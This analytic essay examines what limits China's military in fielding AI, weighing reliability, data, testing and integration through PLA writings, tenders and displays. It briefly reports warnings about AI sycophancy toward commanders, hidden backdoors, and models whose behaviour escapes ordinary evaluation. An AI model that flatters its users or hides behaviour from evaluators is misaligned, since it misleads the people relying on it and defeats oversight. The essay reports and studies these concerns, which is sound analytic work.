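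The column on what makes fielding jump best distinguishes the explanations. If chips are the binding constraint, for example, PLA fielding should slow after the United States tightens its export controls, at least once existing stocks run down. Bresnick writes in *China Bets Big on Military AI* that the controls have impeded China's AI ambitions "to some degree", but slower AI development does not by itself show that fielding has slowed. The article also suggests that centralised decision-making may limit the PLA's use of decision support systems. If so, fielding of tools that help junior officers choose a course of action should lag even when the tools have tested well.

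Early adoption in logistics tells an outsider much less about which constraint binds, because it could occur under nearly any of them. Supply records are often plentiful, a planning program may run on ordinary computers, and its advice seldom threatens a commander's authority.

More than one constraint may bind. MCC usually finds two or three in a country, and Rodrik expects the evidence to narrow a long list of candidates without settling the question decisively. A short list that excluded reliability would still be useful for the argument about assurance knowledge.

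### Why a frequent complaint is not proof

The simplest way to find out what holds back a military, counting its members' complaints, would miss projects that never began. Economists have had the same problem with surveys of company managers, which reach only existing firms and miss those that a shortage prevented from starting. Lippolis calls this the "camel and hippo problem". If a military project never began because the data for it did not exist, its would-be engineers have no unreliable software to write about, and the lack of data may go uncounted.

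Complaints also reflect the circumstances of the person making them. *Where Are the Real Bottlenecks?* (Carlin, Schaffer and Seabright, 2006) treats managers' answers as a measure of what an obstacle costs their own firm, and that cost can vary with the firm as well as the obstacle. An engineer who works on target recognition will probably rank errors above a lack of radio links, and a signals officer may do the opposite. Hahn objects that complaints can still be informative, since even a camel in the desert would probably worry about water. This objection is reasonable, but it only supports using complaints as a starting point for the other tests.

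Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner used Bayesian reasoning to weigh such clues, as Lippolis explains. A symptom should change an analyst's mind only to the extent that it is more likely when a constraint binds than when it does not. Suppose an analyst gives reliability a 20% chance of being the PLA's binding constraint. If it is, there is a 90% chance that Chinese experts will complain about untrustworthy AI. If something else binds, they may well complain anyway, say with a chance of 80%. The probability after finding the complaints is

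(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 22%

The complaints have barely changed the analyst's estimate. Suppose the analyst then finds a surge of drone fielding just after a new test standard, which has a 60% chance of appearing if reliability binds and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Starting again from 20%, this would raise the estimate to 60%. A second sign of the same strength would raise it to 90% if it were independent of the first, but many articles repeating one another would not count as independent signs.

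### How far to trust the record

High-level plans are weak evidence of what a military does with AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that critics may dismiss Beijing's public statements as "cheap talk". Its researchers have therefore also read journal articles by PLA officers, defence engineers and academics.

Journal articles have more technical detail, but their authors may not know how well fielded systems work. Bresnick read 130 articles and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. People affiliated with the PLA or its academies wrote only 20 of those. Outsiders may lack access to sensitive information, and even PLA authors may not know about the latest systems or have permission to discuss them. The study also set aside the articles' concerns about the workforce and operational concepts, so it can show that experts complain about reliability,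 but not that they consider it a greater obstacle than those other problems.

Because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, Bresnick also counted recommendations for future development as evidence of present weaknesses. This recovers some of the criticism that authors avoid stating openly, but an engineer who recommends a new test centre may simply want funding for one. State censorship and self-censorship probably also make the articles overstate reliability problems relative to problems with command culture. An author can safely write that algorithms make mistakes, since they do so everywhere, but writing that generals refuse to delegate is riskier.

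Borrowing from American writing could have the same effect. Some of the articles describe how other militaries, mainly the US military, have approached AI, and others discuss problems that all militaries face. Americans write openly about untrustworthy military AI, so a Chinese author can repeat the concern without knowing of any PLA unit that has had the problem. An article that describes a failed trial of a particular PLA system is much better evidence than a general warning.

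Official military newspapers report more often on what units do, but their editors choose stories that serve the leadership's purposes. A report that a brigade plans its supplies with AI may describe an exceptional unit that others are supposed to copy. Criticism of a fault may appear because leaders have started a campaign against it. Such reports are more useful for dating the first use of a system than for judging how common it is.

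Tenders are better evidence of priorities because they involve money. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Analysts can compare requests for test equipment with requests for sensors or processors. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick) uses tenders as evidence about chips. But a tender is only a request, and the product may never arrive or may go unused. Published tenders also omit secret purchases and any testing that suppliers do in-house or the PLA does on its own ranges. A small number of published tenders for testing therefore doesn't prove that the PLA spends little on it.

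Parades are evidence that hardware exists. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* describes the September 2025 parade in Beijing as focused on ground, air and underwater drones and on autonomous combat aircraft, but observers can't learn anything about a drone's software by seeing it on a truck. Exercises can be more informative if observers learn how operators and machines divide the work and what happens under jamming, though organisers can still script the exercise and choose which footage to release.

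Combat is the hardest test because the enemy tries to make the system fail, and commanders' choices show which systems they trust. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so most combat evidence comes from other militaries, whose constraints may differ. Commanders may also use a system heavily at the front only because the alternatives are worse.

Secrecy affects all these sources, but it most affects the comparison between logistics and weapons AI, because the PLA has more reason to hide AI for missile defence than AI for ordering tyres. Even if the PLA had fielded both equally widely, outsiders would see many logistics programs and few weapons programs, which is also what they would expect to see if reliability were the binding constraint.

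## What do Chinese military writers say holds AI back?

Chinese military writers complain that AI is too unreliable for war. They also blame scarce data, weak sensors, fragile communications, vulnerable networks, missing standards and poor testing. The most detailed record of these complaints from 2020 to 2022 is Bresnick's study, which draws on 59 journal articles about obstacles to military AI. Later studies and the PLA's newspaper suggest which complaints have lasted and which are new.

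### The complaints of 2020 to 2022

People affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of the articles, engineers and researchers in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at civilian universities wrote 12. Most of the other 11 gave no affiliation. The most common affiliations were all universities, laboratories and research institutes, with the PLA's National University of Defense Technology first. The articles are therefore a better guide to the worries of people who study and build military AI than to those of the brigade commanders who would have to rely on it.

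Bresnick's search method may make Chinese writers look more worried about trust than a broader sample would. Bresnick searched titles and abstracts for seven pairs of terms. Six combined AI or machine learning with deterrence, nuclear weapons or strategic stability (a situation in which no state sees an advantage in striking first), and the seventh combined AI with "weapon". This search favours articles about uses where an error could be catastrophic, and probably misses most articles about supply planning or translation.

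Bresnick sorts the worries about trustworthiness under six headings and gives examples of each.

| Concern | Examples listed | What the writers feared |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 8 | Nobody can see why a neural network gave its answer, which is a particular danger in early warning and nuclear command |
| Predictability | 4 | Software that learns from data may behave unexpectedly and cause accidents |
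| Reliability | 3 | Unreliable AI is hard to use in war, and unreliable weapons could start a conflict between great powers |
| Controllability | 2 | People may be unable to control AI fully, so its military use needs restrictions |
| Robustness and security | 2 | An enemy can fool a neural network with inputs designed to deceive it |
| Bias | 1 | Image recognition may make systematic errors |

The numbers are counts of the examples Bresnick lists, not of the articles that raised each worry. Explainability has the most examples, but it differs from reliability. A recogniser that nobody can explain may still identify tanks correctly 99 times in 100, and testers can establish that by counting its errors. Only the rows on predictability, reliability and robustness, which hold nine of the 20 examples, clearly concern how consistently a system performs. Knowing how to test AI would help most directly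 with those nine, although a good test record might also persuade a commander to accept software that nobody can explain.

The writers expected soldiers who did not trust an AI system to use it badly or not at all. But Bresnick gives no example of a unit that switched a system off for this reason.

The writers generally agreed that test and evaluation is essential for building trust in intelligent systems, but they found several faults with China's. It lacked standards to guide the development of AI-enabled systems. Trials were expensive and could be dangerous. No test programme could cover every situation that an autonomous weapon might meet in war. Testers also had no good way to measure how intelligent a system was, which made it harder to trust.

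Assurance knowledge would ease some of these problems more than others. An experienced military could share a test standard or a method for getting more information from each expensive trial, but it could not make every battlefield situation testable, because no military knows how to do that. The writers' proposals included standard datasets for testing AI-enabled missiles, simulation methods for algorithms and weapons, and dedicated test sites for unmanned equipment. Some wanted every supplier to test its own component before the components were connected, so a drone would have to pass alone before it flew in a swarm. According to Bresnick, T&E for military AI had only recently become a topic of interest, and the articles give more detail on how to build a testing system than on what was wrong with the existing one.

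The remaining barriers had less to do with proving that AI works. The writers complained that the PLA kept some of its data on paper and had no recent combat to learn from. Chinese sensors were worse than the best foreign ones. Data links lacked bandwidth and were easy to jam, and hackers could get into the networks. Engineers were developing weapons and software without common standards, which made them hard to connect.

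Several of these barriers also make AI unreliable. Some writers feared that software trained on data from exercises, which lack the scale and intensity of combat, would behave differently in a real war. An analyst could reasonably count an article that raises this fear as a complaint about either reliability or data.

Bresnick does not rank the barriers, but notes that, according to the articles, the lack of robust standards and test and evaluation resources is among the most serious threats to the combat systems China wants. This supports the idea that the PLA is short of assurance knowledge, but does not establish that this shortage limits fielding more than the other barriers do. Many of the missing standards are for making equipment work together, which is an integration problem. Bresnick also doubts how well the writers' perceptions match reality and warns against taking their arguments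 at face value.

### What has changed since 2022

Three later studies used different material. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, reviewed about 370 articles on military theory published in 2023 in PLA Daily, the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. Of these, 132 dealt with military AI. Wang and colleagues drew on 16 journals and newspapers from 2024 and 2025. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, ran keyword searches on more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles from January 2018 to June 2026. Only Lim followed one publication over several years, so differences among the other studies may reflect their sources rather than a change in Chinese opinion.

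Chinese military writers have continued to complain about data. In the 2023 articles, they pointed out that machine learning needs a lot of labelled data, while reconnaissance and intercepted messages supply unlabelled data, some of it faked by the enemy. Wang and colleagues name data scarcity, together with inadequate algorithms, as one of three gaps in their material. Lim found some 340 PLA Daily articles that link AI to data quality. The annual count rose from nine in 2018 to 77 in 2025, and there were another 71 in the first half of 2026. In some of these articles, writers warn that a model with skewed training data might direct fire at secondary targets. In others, they warn of a "high score, low ability" trap, in which a narrow training set produces software that does well only in evaluation. Good testing should catch such software, so here too the complaint about data overlaps with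 one about reliability.

Worries about escalation seem to have faded, but the apparent change may come from differences in the sources. Most of the writers Bresnick cites thought that AI could undermine strategic stability, and Takagi found fears of runaway weapons and unintended escalation in the newspaper articles from 2023. Wang and colleagues found little discussion of either in 2024 and 2025, but much of the research they cite is about engineering problems, such as tracking ships or planning routes for drone swarms, and engineers working on those have little reason to discuss escalation.

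Chinese writers now pay attention to the people using AI as well as to the software. The other two gaps in the review by Wang and colleagues are military decision-makers' lack of AI literacy and the new vulnerabilities that AI brings, including hidden backdoors and "information cocoons". *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that PLA Daily returned to these cocoons in June 2026 in a warning about sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear. The newspaper's contributor called it a "severe threat" because a model that confirms a commander's prejudices and ignores the alternatives makes miscalculation more likely.

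Sycophancy is a reliability problem that leads commanders to trust AI too much rather than too little, because agreeable advice is easy to accept. The contributor also described generative AI as moving rapidly into command, intelligence assessment and war games, which makes it hard to argue that distrust is keeping it out. If the PLA learned to test for sycophancy, it might use these tools for fewer tasks.

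### Good in the laboratory, poor on exercise

The Chinese text that best fits the reliability argument is Zeng and Zheng (2026), *以工程化思维推进算法转化应用* ("Using engineering thinking to turn algorithms into applications"), published in PLA Daily on 11 June. Zeng and Zheng describe algorithms that get excellent results in the laboratory but often adapt poorly, become less stable and handle interference badly on real exercise grounds.

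Zeng and Zheng blame a research culture that pursues high scores under ideal conditions. They argue that military algorithms must be highly reliable, explainable and hard to deceive or jam, with zero tolerance for error. They say engineers should therefore put reliability and stability ahead of the highest laboratory scores. They also criticise current testing, most of which takes place in idealised settings with simple interference and too little opposition. They want routine tests in bad weather, difficult terrain and heavy electronic interference. Testers would also cut communications, make equipment fail and use camouflage against the software.

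An outsider would expect to find articles like this one if reliability were holding back the PLA. Zeng and Zheng describe existing prototypes that perform worse in the field than in tests, and their proposed remedy includes better tests. This is more specific than a general warning about black boxes. But they name no system, unit or failed trial, so a reader cannot tell how many projects have stalled because of poor reliability.

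Better testing is also only one of the four changes they ask for. The first is common data formats, communication protocols and equipment interfaces. Without these, they argue, even the most advanced algorithm is hard to build into weapons and use at scale. They also want developers to train algorithms on deceptive battlefield examples and to shrink large models until they run on front-line equipment. Finally, they want quicker approval of routine updates, because existing procedures slow down improvement. If the missing interfaces are a strict bottleneck, the PLA could not field AI at scale until it had them, however good its testing. If their absence only reduces the benefit of better testing, then improving either testing or interfaces would help straight away.

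An analyst should give this article only somewhat more weight than a general complaint. Suppose again that the analyst starts with a 20% chance that reliability is the binding constraint. Suppose also that an article like Zeng and Zheng's has a 60% chance of appearing if reliability binds, and a 40% chance if something else does, such as integration. Reading it would raise the estimate to about 27%.

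Other PLA Daily articles describe problems that testing could not solve. A contributor to PLA Daily (2023) wrote that unmanned vehicles and aircraft could not yet fight in one formation with crewed ones because their basic performance was too weak, they had too little autonomy for a fast and hard-fought battle, and they had been developed under separate technical standards.

### Confidence in the same newspaper

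PLA Daily also prints much more confident accounts of Chinese AI. In *走好中国特色人工智能创新发展之路* ("Following a Chinese path of AI innovation"), Li, Li and Cheng (2026) interview Zhang Shuangxi, a researcher at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences. In the July 2026 interview, Zhang says Chinese AI is level with the rest of the world overall and ahead in some fields. Asked about its weaknesses, Zhang names basic theory and original algorithms, high-end chips and sensors, and the slow move of research from the laboratory into large-scale use, but not untrustworthy AI.

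The omission is only weak evidence against the reliability argument. Zhang Shuangxi wrote about Chinese AI in general, with examples from medicine, factories and weather forecasting, in an article celebrating national self-reliance. A person could hold these views and still believe missile crews distrust their software. The remark about research stuck in laboratories is more relevant, because Zeng and Zheng describe the same problem. Zhang Shuangxi attributes it to poor links between universities, institutes and industry, and doesn't mention software failing its trials.

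The newspaper's writing on command is similarly mixed. *理解把握智能化战争认知方式变革* ("Understanding how intelligentized warfare changes cognition"; Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng, 2026) describes algorithms that combine data from many sources within seconds and filter out unreliable data. In its account, commanders receive a constantly updated picture of the battle, with estimates of how likely each enemy action is. The article describes a form of war in general terms, so it is better evidence of what the PLA hopes to get from AI than of what its units have.

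Less than three weeks earlier, *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* (2026) ("A close look at uncertainty in intelligentized command"), published in PLA Daily, was more cautious. It accepted that AI makes the battlefield far more transparent, but argued that uncertainty survives in a less visible form at every link in the chain of command. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *辩证看待精确指挥* ("A dialectical view of precise command"), had warned in June that a flood of information can create new kinds of fog. They advised commanders to learn to decide without waiting for complete and clear information. They meant uncertainty about the battle, not about software, but a military that took this advice seriously would be unlikely to insist on proof before using a helpful tool.

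A researcher could portray the PLA as worried or confident about AI by quoting different articles from the same newspaper in the same year. Individual quotations are therefore a poor guide to the PLA's view, which is a reason to count articles systematically, as Lim did.

### Are the warnings about human control?

The warnings about AI might serve mainly to justify keeping people, and through them the Party, in charge. According to Lim, PLA Daily articles that explicitly reserve the final decision or the responsibility for a human commander rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Most of that increase comes from the newspaper writing more about AI, as articles mentioning it rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same years. The share that reserve the decision or responsibility for a commander grew somewhat, from 4.7% to 6.1%.

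Lim searched for phrases such as "the commander decides" and "human-in-the-loop" and did not classify the articles by reading each one, so the counts measure how often PLA Daily uses certain language. The newspaper publishes nothing without official authorisation, so the counts reflect the PLA's public position rather than its officers' private beliefs. Lim gives no comparable count for articles about unreliable AI or poor testing, so the figures can't show whether those worries have grown faster or slower than the insistence on human command.

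The case for human command rests largely on responsibility. *作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战* ("How skill in command can meet the challenge of algorithms"), published in PLA Daily in December 2026, credits algorithms with fast calculation and pattern recognition but reserves value judgements and final responsibility for people. No test result could answer this argument, since even a flawless AI system cannot take responsibility for a war. If the PLA means what its newspaper prints, assurance knowledge would do little to widen the range of decisions it lets machines make. It could still speed up the fielding of tools that sort information and draft options, because PLA Daily's writers approve of AI in that role.

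There is less evidence for a political motive. Lim found that Chinese military writers argue for human command on operational grounds well over 20 times as often as on grounds of Party control. But Lim warns against reading too much into this ratio, because professional duty and Party control are not separate in the PLA, and an argument about the battlefield can serve a political purpose.

Official language may also inflate the number of complaints about reliability. Wen and Yang (2026) built their PLA Daily article, *驾驭好人工智能这匹千里马* ("Keeping a firm rein on AI, a swift horse"), around a speech by Xi calling for safe, reliable and controllable AI. The article covers AI governance in general, not weapons. But once Xi has called for reliable AI, any officer can safely write that AI should be more reliable, whether or not their own unit has had trouble with it.

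A wish for human control doesn't explain all the complaints. Zeng and Zheng worry that algorithms cannot cope with interference and camouflage, and they propose tougher tests and better training examples. A writer who only wanted to protect commanders' authority would have little reason to ask for more trustworthy algorithms.

### Do they repeat what every military fears?

Bresnick and Takagi noticed that the Chinese worries closely resemble American ones. Later texts fit the same pattern. *Digital Yes-Men* (2025), in the journal *Global Policy*, examined the risks of sycophantic military AI a year before PLA Daily's warning. In the United States, Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, argued that efforts to bring AI into the military should shift their focus from the reliability of models to how well people and machines think together. This argument suggests that American officers already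 pay considerable attention to reliability.

Neural networks tend to fail in the same ways wherever people use them, so Chinese writers may have come to these worries through their own experience rather than from American publications.

Bresnick separates the shared problems, which cannot by themselves explain a Chinese lag, from those that may be especially relevant to China. The first group includes trustworthy AI, and the second includes military data, sensors, standards, and test and evaluation (T&E). This suggests a narrower version of the reliability argument, in which Chinese military AI is about as trustworthy as anyone else's, but the PLA is worse at finding out which systems work. Assurance knowledge would be particularly valuable to such a military. However, the evidence for this version is limited, because it comes from articles that are now at least four years old and Bresnick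 did not compare the two countries systematically. Data and sensors are also on the list of problems especially relevant to China, and T&E for AI is a weak point in the United States too.

### Would these writers wait for proof?

At least one Chinese writer expected militaries to use AI despite doubts about its reliability, which would mean that reliability is not what limits fielding. A contributor to PLA Daily (2020) wrote that AI is too immature for anyone to guarantee that it will be robust and predictable. It would be even less reliable in war, since enemies would feed the systems poisoned data and several AI systems on one battlefield might conflict with one another. The contributor still expected states to press ahead, because AI promises a strategic advantage and no great power dares to fall behind. The article describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side acts in its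 own interest and both end up worse off.

The writers in Bresnick's study also appeared to favour developing military AI, despite calling it a "double-edged sword". Bresnick mentions at least one who explicitly urged caution in applying it. But support for development is weaker evidence than support for use, since a writer can want the PLA to build a weapon and still expect commanders to refuse to rely on it.

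Takagi asked why the PLA would bet on AI when its writers know the weaknesses so well. Some of them believe that AI will acquire abilities it now lacks, given enough data and large enough networks, and they point to ChatGPT as evidence. One article gives the example of the manure that 300,000 horses left on London's streets in the early 20th century, which disappeared when cars replaced the horses. It suggests that new forms of warfare based on AI might likewise make many of today's military problems irrelevant. These writers are counting on better models to overcome the present limits, and they give little weight to better testing.

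For some uses, the Chinese writers may be right about what holds AI back. Wang and colleagues judge that existing AI is well suited to finding and classifying possible targets, but that automating the decisions that follow will probably take a large jump in its quality. They argue that current systems lack a good enough internal model of how the world works. Good testing would show a military that such a system was not ready, but the military would still have to wait for a better one.

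Wang and colleagues cite researchers at the engineering university of the PLA's Joint Logistics Support Force, who wrote in 2025 that the PLA cannot yet use AI to optimise supply work, partly because of the reliability of algorithms. The researchers also named energy supply and the difficulty of controlling the movements of humanoid robots. If unreliable algorithms are a problem even in supply work, where many mistakes do little harm, they are probably a bigger one in air defence. But better test methods would not solve the energy supply problem.

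## What do the PLA's purchases and deployments show?

Unlike its writers' complaints, the PLA's purchases show which of its doubts about AI it acts on. In 2023 and 2024 it published more than 9,000 AI-related tenders, about 12 a day. Many were for the kinds of AI that Chinese writers call unreliable, including software that recognises targets or advises commanders.

### What the PLA wants to buy

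Probasco and colleagues used keywords and an OpenAI language model to pick these tenders from a larger collection of procurement documents. The model also translated the tenders, and the researchers checked some of the translations. They then read many of the tenders themselves, concentrating on command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting. They left most tenders for robots, autonomous vehicles, satellites, chips and training to later studies. The 9,000 tenders do not represent 9,000 separate AI systems, because the researchers defined "AI-related" broadly enough to include data collection and hardware that might run AI. When in doubt, they usually kept a tender, even where an "algorithm" for tracking satellites might have been ordinary orbital mechanics.

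The PLA wanted its commanders to have decision support systems that would predict unrest, political tension and natural disasters from news, social media and business data. It also wanted help allocating resources and setting military objectives. One system was to control more than 80 airborne systems at once, over distances of more than 200 miles.

Most of the targeting tenders were for finding, identifying and tracking targets. The PLA asked for software to recognise submarines by sound, spot camouflaged soldiers and follow ships by combining data from several sensors. Its sensor fusion requests ranged from cleaning up one sensor's weak signal to merging data from drone cameras, thermal imagers and satellites, some of them foreign. A person can check a ship's reported position before anyone fires. But the PLA also wanted software to help missiles tell targets from background clutter and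 to help torpedoes home in, uses that do not tolerate errors because a person has little chance to correct them.

The PLA wanted surveillance systems mostly to protect its own bases. One tender covered more than 1,000 cameras and 250 drones, and another required storage for at least five million faces. The PLA also asked for tools to make and detect deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) and for software to screen the online activity of thousands of people, possibly its own staff.

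### Small contracts and short deadlines

Most of the tenders had small budgets, and many gave the supplier only three to six months. Probasco and colleagues think many were trial purchases or prototypes. In their view, the PLA expects little of any single project but wants to learn quickly what works.

On this reading, the purchases are a kind of testing, since an army can buy several cheap versions of a tool and keep the best. How much it learns depends on how thoroughly it tests them. In the earlier example, where half the designs succeed 95% of the time and half succeed 70% of the time, one successful demonstration raises the chance that a design is one of the better ones from 50% to only 58%. A three-month project could provide more evidence, because a month of field trials at ten a day would supply the roughly 300 needed to show a 99% success rate, if none failed. But all those trials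 would take place in one season, and probably without an opponent trying to fool the software, so they could easily miss the exercise-ground failures that Zeng and Zheng describe.

The budgets may also be small because they come from public tenders, which the PLA uses partly to reach companies that have not worked for it before. Probasco and colleagues found no major weapons among these tenders. Their study also excludes classified projects, where failures may have the worst consequences and testing should be toughest.

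Many tenders excluded companies less than three years old. This rule could be a crude substitute for assurance, since a buyer that cannot easily test a product may rely on the supplier's record. It could equally be a precaution against fraud. The PLA does not always apply the rule, and has requested models from DeepSeek, a company founded in 2023.

Probasco and colleagues do not know which projects produced a working system, how well those systems performed, or whether units adopted them. They also did not count the tenders by task or technique, because some were too vague and others covered several. The study therefore cannot show whether the PLA asks for targeting software more often than translation software, or what share of its money goes to testing.

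### How much does the PLA spend on proof?

Some tenders included measurable limits on error, most clearly in base security. The PLA asked for cameras with an "erroneous capture rate" below one in 10 million, and for the ability to identify people from a picture of the side of the face with up to 97% accuracy. If an erroneous capture means matching a face to the wrong person, confirming the first limit would take about 30 million comparisons without a mistake. That many would be impractical to run at a base gate, but a computer could run them easily using photographs of 7,750 people, which can form 30 million pairs. Pairs that share a face are not fully independent, so a careful test would use more pairs.

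Face recognition is a mature commercial product in which China is a leader, so an officer writing a tender for it can borrow an error limit that suppliers already understand. No equally familiar limit exists for how often targeting software may mistake a plywood tank for a real one. Probasco and colleagues' examples from targeting tenders contain no error limit, although some of these tenders set standards for data quality. But their study was not about testing, and the PLA may put its accuracy requirements in unpublished documents.

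In a tender for deepfake detection, the PLA came closer to buying assurance. It sought four detection models and three benchmark datasets, which are standard sets of examples for measuring performance. Several detectors can make up for one another's weaknesses. If each missed 20% of fakes, and their errors were independent, all four would miss the same fake only 0.16% of the time. But if each also wrongly flagged 5% of genuine videos, again independently, at least one would raise a false alarm on about 19% of them. Testing the detectors on the benchmarks would show whether they make different mistakes and how many false alarms they raise.

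The PLA also asked for tools to stress-test encryption, test quantum-resistant algorithms, and measure the performance of quantum software. It evidently knows how to buy testing tools, although these were not for testing AI.

Chinese researchers are interested in evaluating military AI too. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, draws on a 2024 Chinese paper that covers an evaluation framework for large military models. But the evaluation in Cheung's main example was thin. Researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences adapted Llama, an open model from the American company Meta, into a military question-answering model called ChatBIT. They compared it with Vicuna-13B, another model adapted from Llama, using two automatic scores for the quality of translations and summaries, plus some sample questions. ChatBIT did better, and the researchers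 argued that it was ready to support military operations. Such scores measure raw performance, not how often ChatBIT would mislead an intelligence officer whose sources included enemy deception.

Contests can also work as tests if organisers give every entrant the same hard problems. PLA Daily reported that the final of the first "Zhiguan Cup", a contest for algorithms that help units manage their equipment, took place in Changsha on 4 December 2026. Such a contest is very different from a weapons test, but it suggests that the PLA sees a use for open competition between algorithms.

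The PLA therefore appears to spend some money on assurance, most visibly where civilian industry already has agreed measures. The total is unknown because published tenders don't cover in-house testing.

### Xi's call for wider use and harder tests

At a Politburo study session on 30 July 2026, Xi Jinping called for both more military use of unmanned intelligent technologies and "rigorous combat-oriented test and evaluation", according to Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026).

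A leader would give such an order if he believed commanders were waiting for proof that equipment worked, but also if he feared units were taking in equipment that did not work. In the second case, better testing would slow fielding. In Xinhua's account, Xi did not make wider use conditional on better tests.

Xi's remark about testing also came in a passage on combat capability in general, alongside training and readiness, rather than one specifically about AI. He then called for a continued fight against corruption and better supervision of major projects. Tougher trials would help with both by exposing suppliers who deliver poor equipment. Xi made testing a priority for the whole PLA, but the speech is weak evidence that unreliability is holding back AI.

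### What units use and what the PLA displays

The most specific accounts of units using AI in 2026 come from training. In one unit of the Information Support Force, which runs military networks, trainee telephone operators practise on a platform that plays them calls over the noise of jets and scores their replies. The unit's leaders told PLA Daily that the platform had greatly shortened recruits' training. The battalion commander said data is the foundation of an intelligent platform, and staff keep adding recordings from daily duty and exercises.

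Zhang Kejin, Li and Mao (2026) describe in *用好AI为战斗力赋能，“虚拟战场”越来越接近实战* ("Using AI well to add combat power") how a Rocket Force brigade used AI to upgrade its simulator. The simulator reproduces the movements of real troops on a virtual battlefield, sets an intelligent opponent against them and shows which team reacted slowly. Before the upgrade, soldiers had complained that training on it felt like playing a video game. PLA Daily's *用AI思维促进实战实训* (2026) ("Using AI thinking to improve realistic training") reports that an air force simulator produces a tactical assessment as soon as a fighter pilot finishes a difficult manoeuvre.

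Other uses are more modest. Meng and Sun (2026), in *运用AI为教育授课赋能，让老传统在官兵心中“活起来”* ("Using AI to bring old traditions to life"), describe how a political instructor in an army brigade made a history video with AI software after seeing soldiers watch AI-made clips. The soldiers lost interest halfway through the video, so the instructor shortened it and added questions. Secrecy is the only condition on using the software that Meng and Sun mention.

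It is less clear whether the PLA regularly uses language models. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a report on Chinese AI models, with an annex on the developer Zhipu and the PLA's Cyberspace Force. ChinaTechNews' *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) summarises its evidence. The PLA sought servers that could run DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen for a command system. It was also interested in using AI for simulated cyberattacks, medical records and advice to doctors, and explored running several Chinese models on isolated networks to write software. Most of this evidence concerns what the PLA wanted or explored and does not show regular use, despite the article's headline.

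China has mostly exhibited AI weapons rather than deployed them. The Department of War's latest report, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), describes the AI features China advertised with its new weapons as either "aspirational" or modest and narrow. At the 2024 Zhuhai air show, exhibitors presented a model of a two-seat stealth fighter meant to command drones, along with trucks and aircraft meant to launch them. The unmanned systems China advertised as using AI generally still needed people to set fixed targets in advance, steer them remotely or give them extensive instructions. AI and unmanned systems increasingly appear in PLA exercises, though their use there may be experimental. The report mostly covers 2024, and the software may have improved since.

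| Kind of AI | Best public evidence | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Training and assessment | PLA Daily's accounts of particular units, 2026 | Use by some units |
| Cyber operations | Department of War on state-affiliated hackers, 2024 | Use in real operations, though not necessarily by the PLA |
| Language models for command and staff work | Procurement records, research models | Interest and experiments |
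| Drone swarms | A televised test, air show exhibits | A working demonstration |
| Combat drones and robot vehicles | Parades, air shows, exercises | Hardware exists, with uncertain autonomy |
| Target recognition | Tenders | Demand |

### The four signs

An outsider can now look for the four signs of a binding constraint: a high price for the scarce thing, a jump in fielding when it becomes available, costly workarounds, and success among users who need little of it.

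The prices the PLA pays are hard to interpret. Its published tenders show many small, fast purchases rather than generous payments for testing and proven systems, and it seems willing to buy things that may fail. This fits a military that experiments despite unreliability, but it would also fit one that buys cheap prototypes through public tenders and spends heavily on secret tests of its important systems.

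There has been no clear test of whether fielding rises sharply when assurance improves. Xi's instructions may provide one. If they lead to better trials, and AI systems that had stalled then reach units, reliability would look much more like the binding constraint. But Xi asked for wider use and closer supervision at the same time, so an outsider would need to compare systems that went through the new trials with similar ones that didn't.

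There is slightly more evidence about better models. The PLA has shown interest in DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and models from MiniMax, and in running them on its own isolated networks. This suggests that for office work and programming, it lacked capable models it could run itself more than it lacked proof that they work. Buying a server is still only a step towards fielding. The House Homeland Security Committee also warns American users that the behaviour of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. A PLA unit relying on ordinary evaluations could miss the same faults.

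The workarounds fit a reliability problem better. Steering a drone remotely, or giving it a fixed target before take-off, lets the PLA use the drone without relying on decisions that its software might get wrong. However, an enemy can jam the remote operator's radio link, and a target chosen before take-off may move. Buying four deepfake detectors instead of one is another way to compensate for unreliable software. But the PLA could be using remote control either because the software finds targets inconsistently or because it cannot find them at all, and in the second case the PLA needs better models.

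Even a task as simple as counting pull-ups can involve a human check. PLA Daily's *“AI考官”让违规动作无处遁形* (2026) ("The 'AI examiner' leaves rule-breaking nowhere to hide") describes a Rocket Force corporal at a year-end fitness test who asks for a re-check after the system announces that a pull-up was not up to standard and will not count. A re-check can correct errors in a fitness test, but a crew with seconds to stop a missile has no time for one.

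The last sign, the pattern of early use, matches the reliability argument's prediction. Units report using AI to train telephone operators, score pilots and liven up history lessons, where a mistake wastes little more than time. Hacking is also a natural early use, because hackers can usually try again after a failed intrusion, and so are influence campaigns. DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025) quotes an earlier Pentagon finding that PLA researchers complained of too few staff with the languages and cultural knowledge to write convincing foreign content, a shortage that generative AI could make up for. By contrast, the evidence for target recognition and AI-controlled weapons consists mainly of tenders, displays and exercises.

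However, the early uses also avoid most of the other obstacles. A training simulator needs no link to a missile launcher, takes no authority from a commander, and can generate much of its own data. PLA Daily can also write freely about fitness tests, but not about the software in an air defence battery. A shortage of data, poor integration or secrecy could therefore produce the same pattern.

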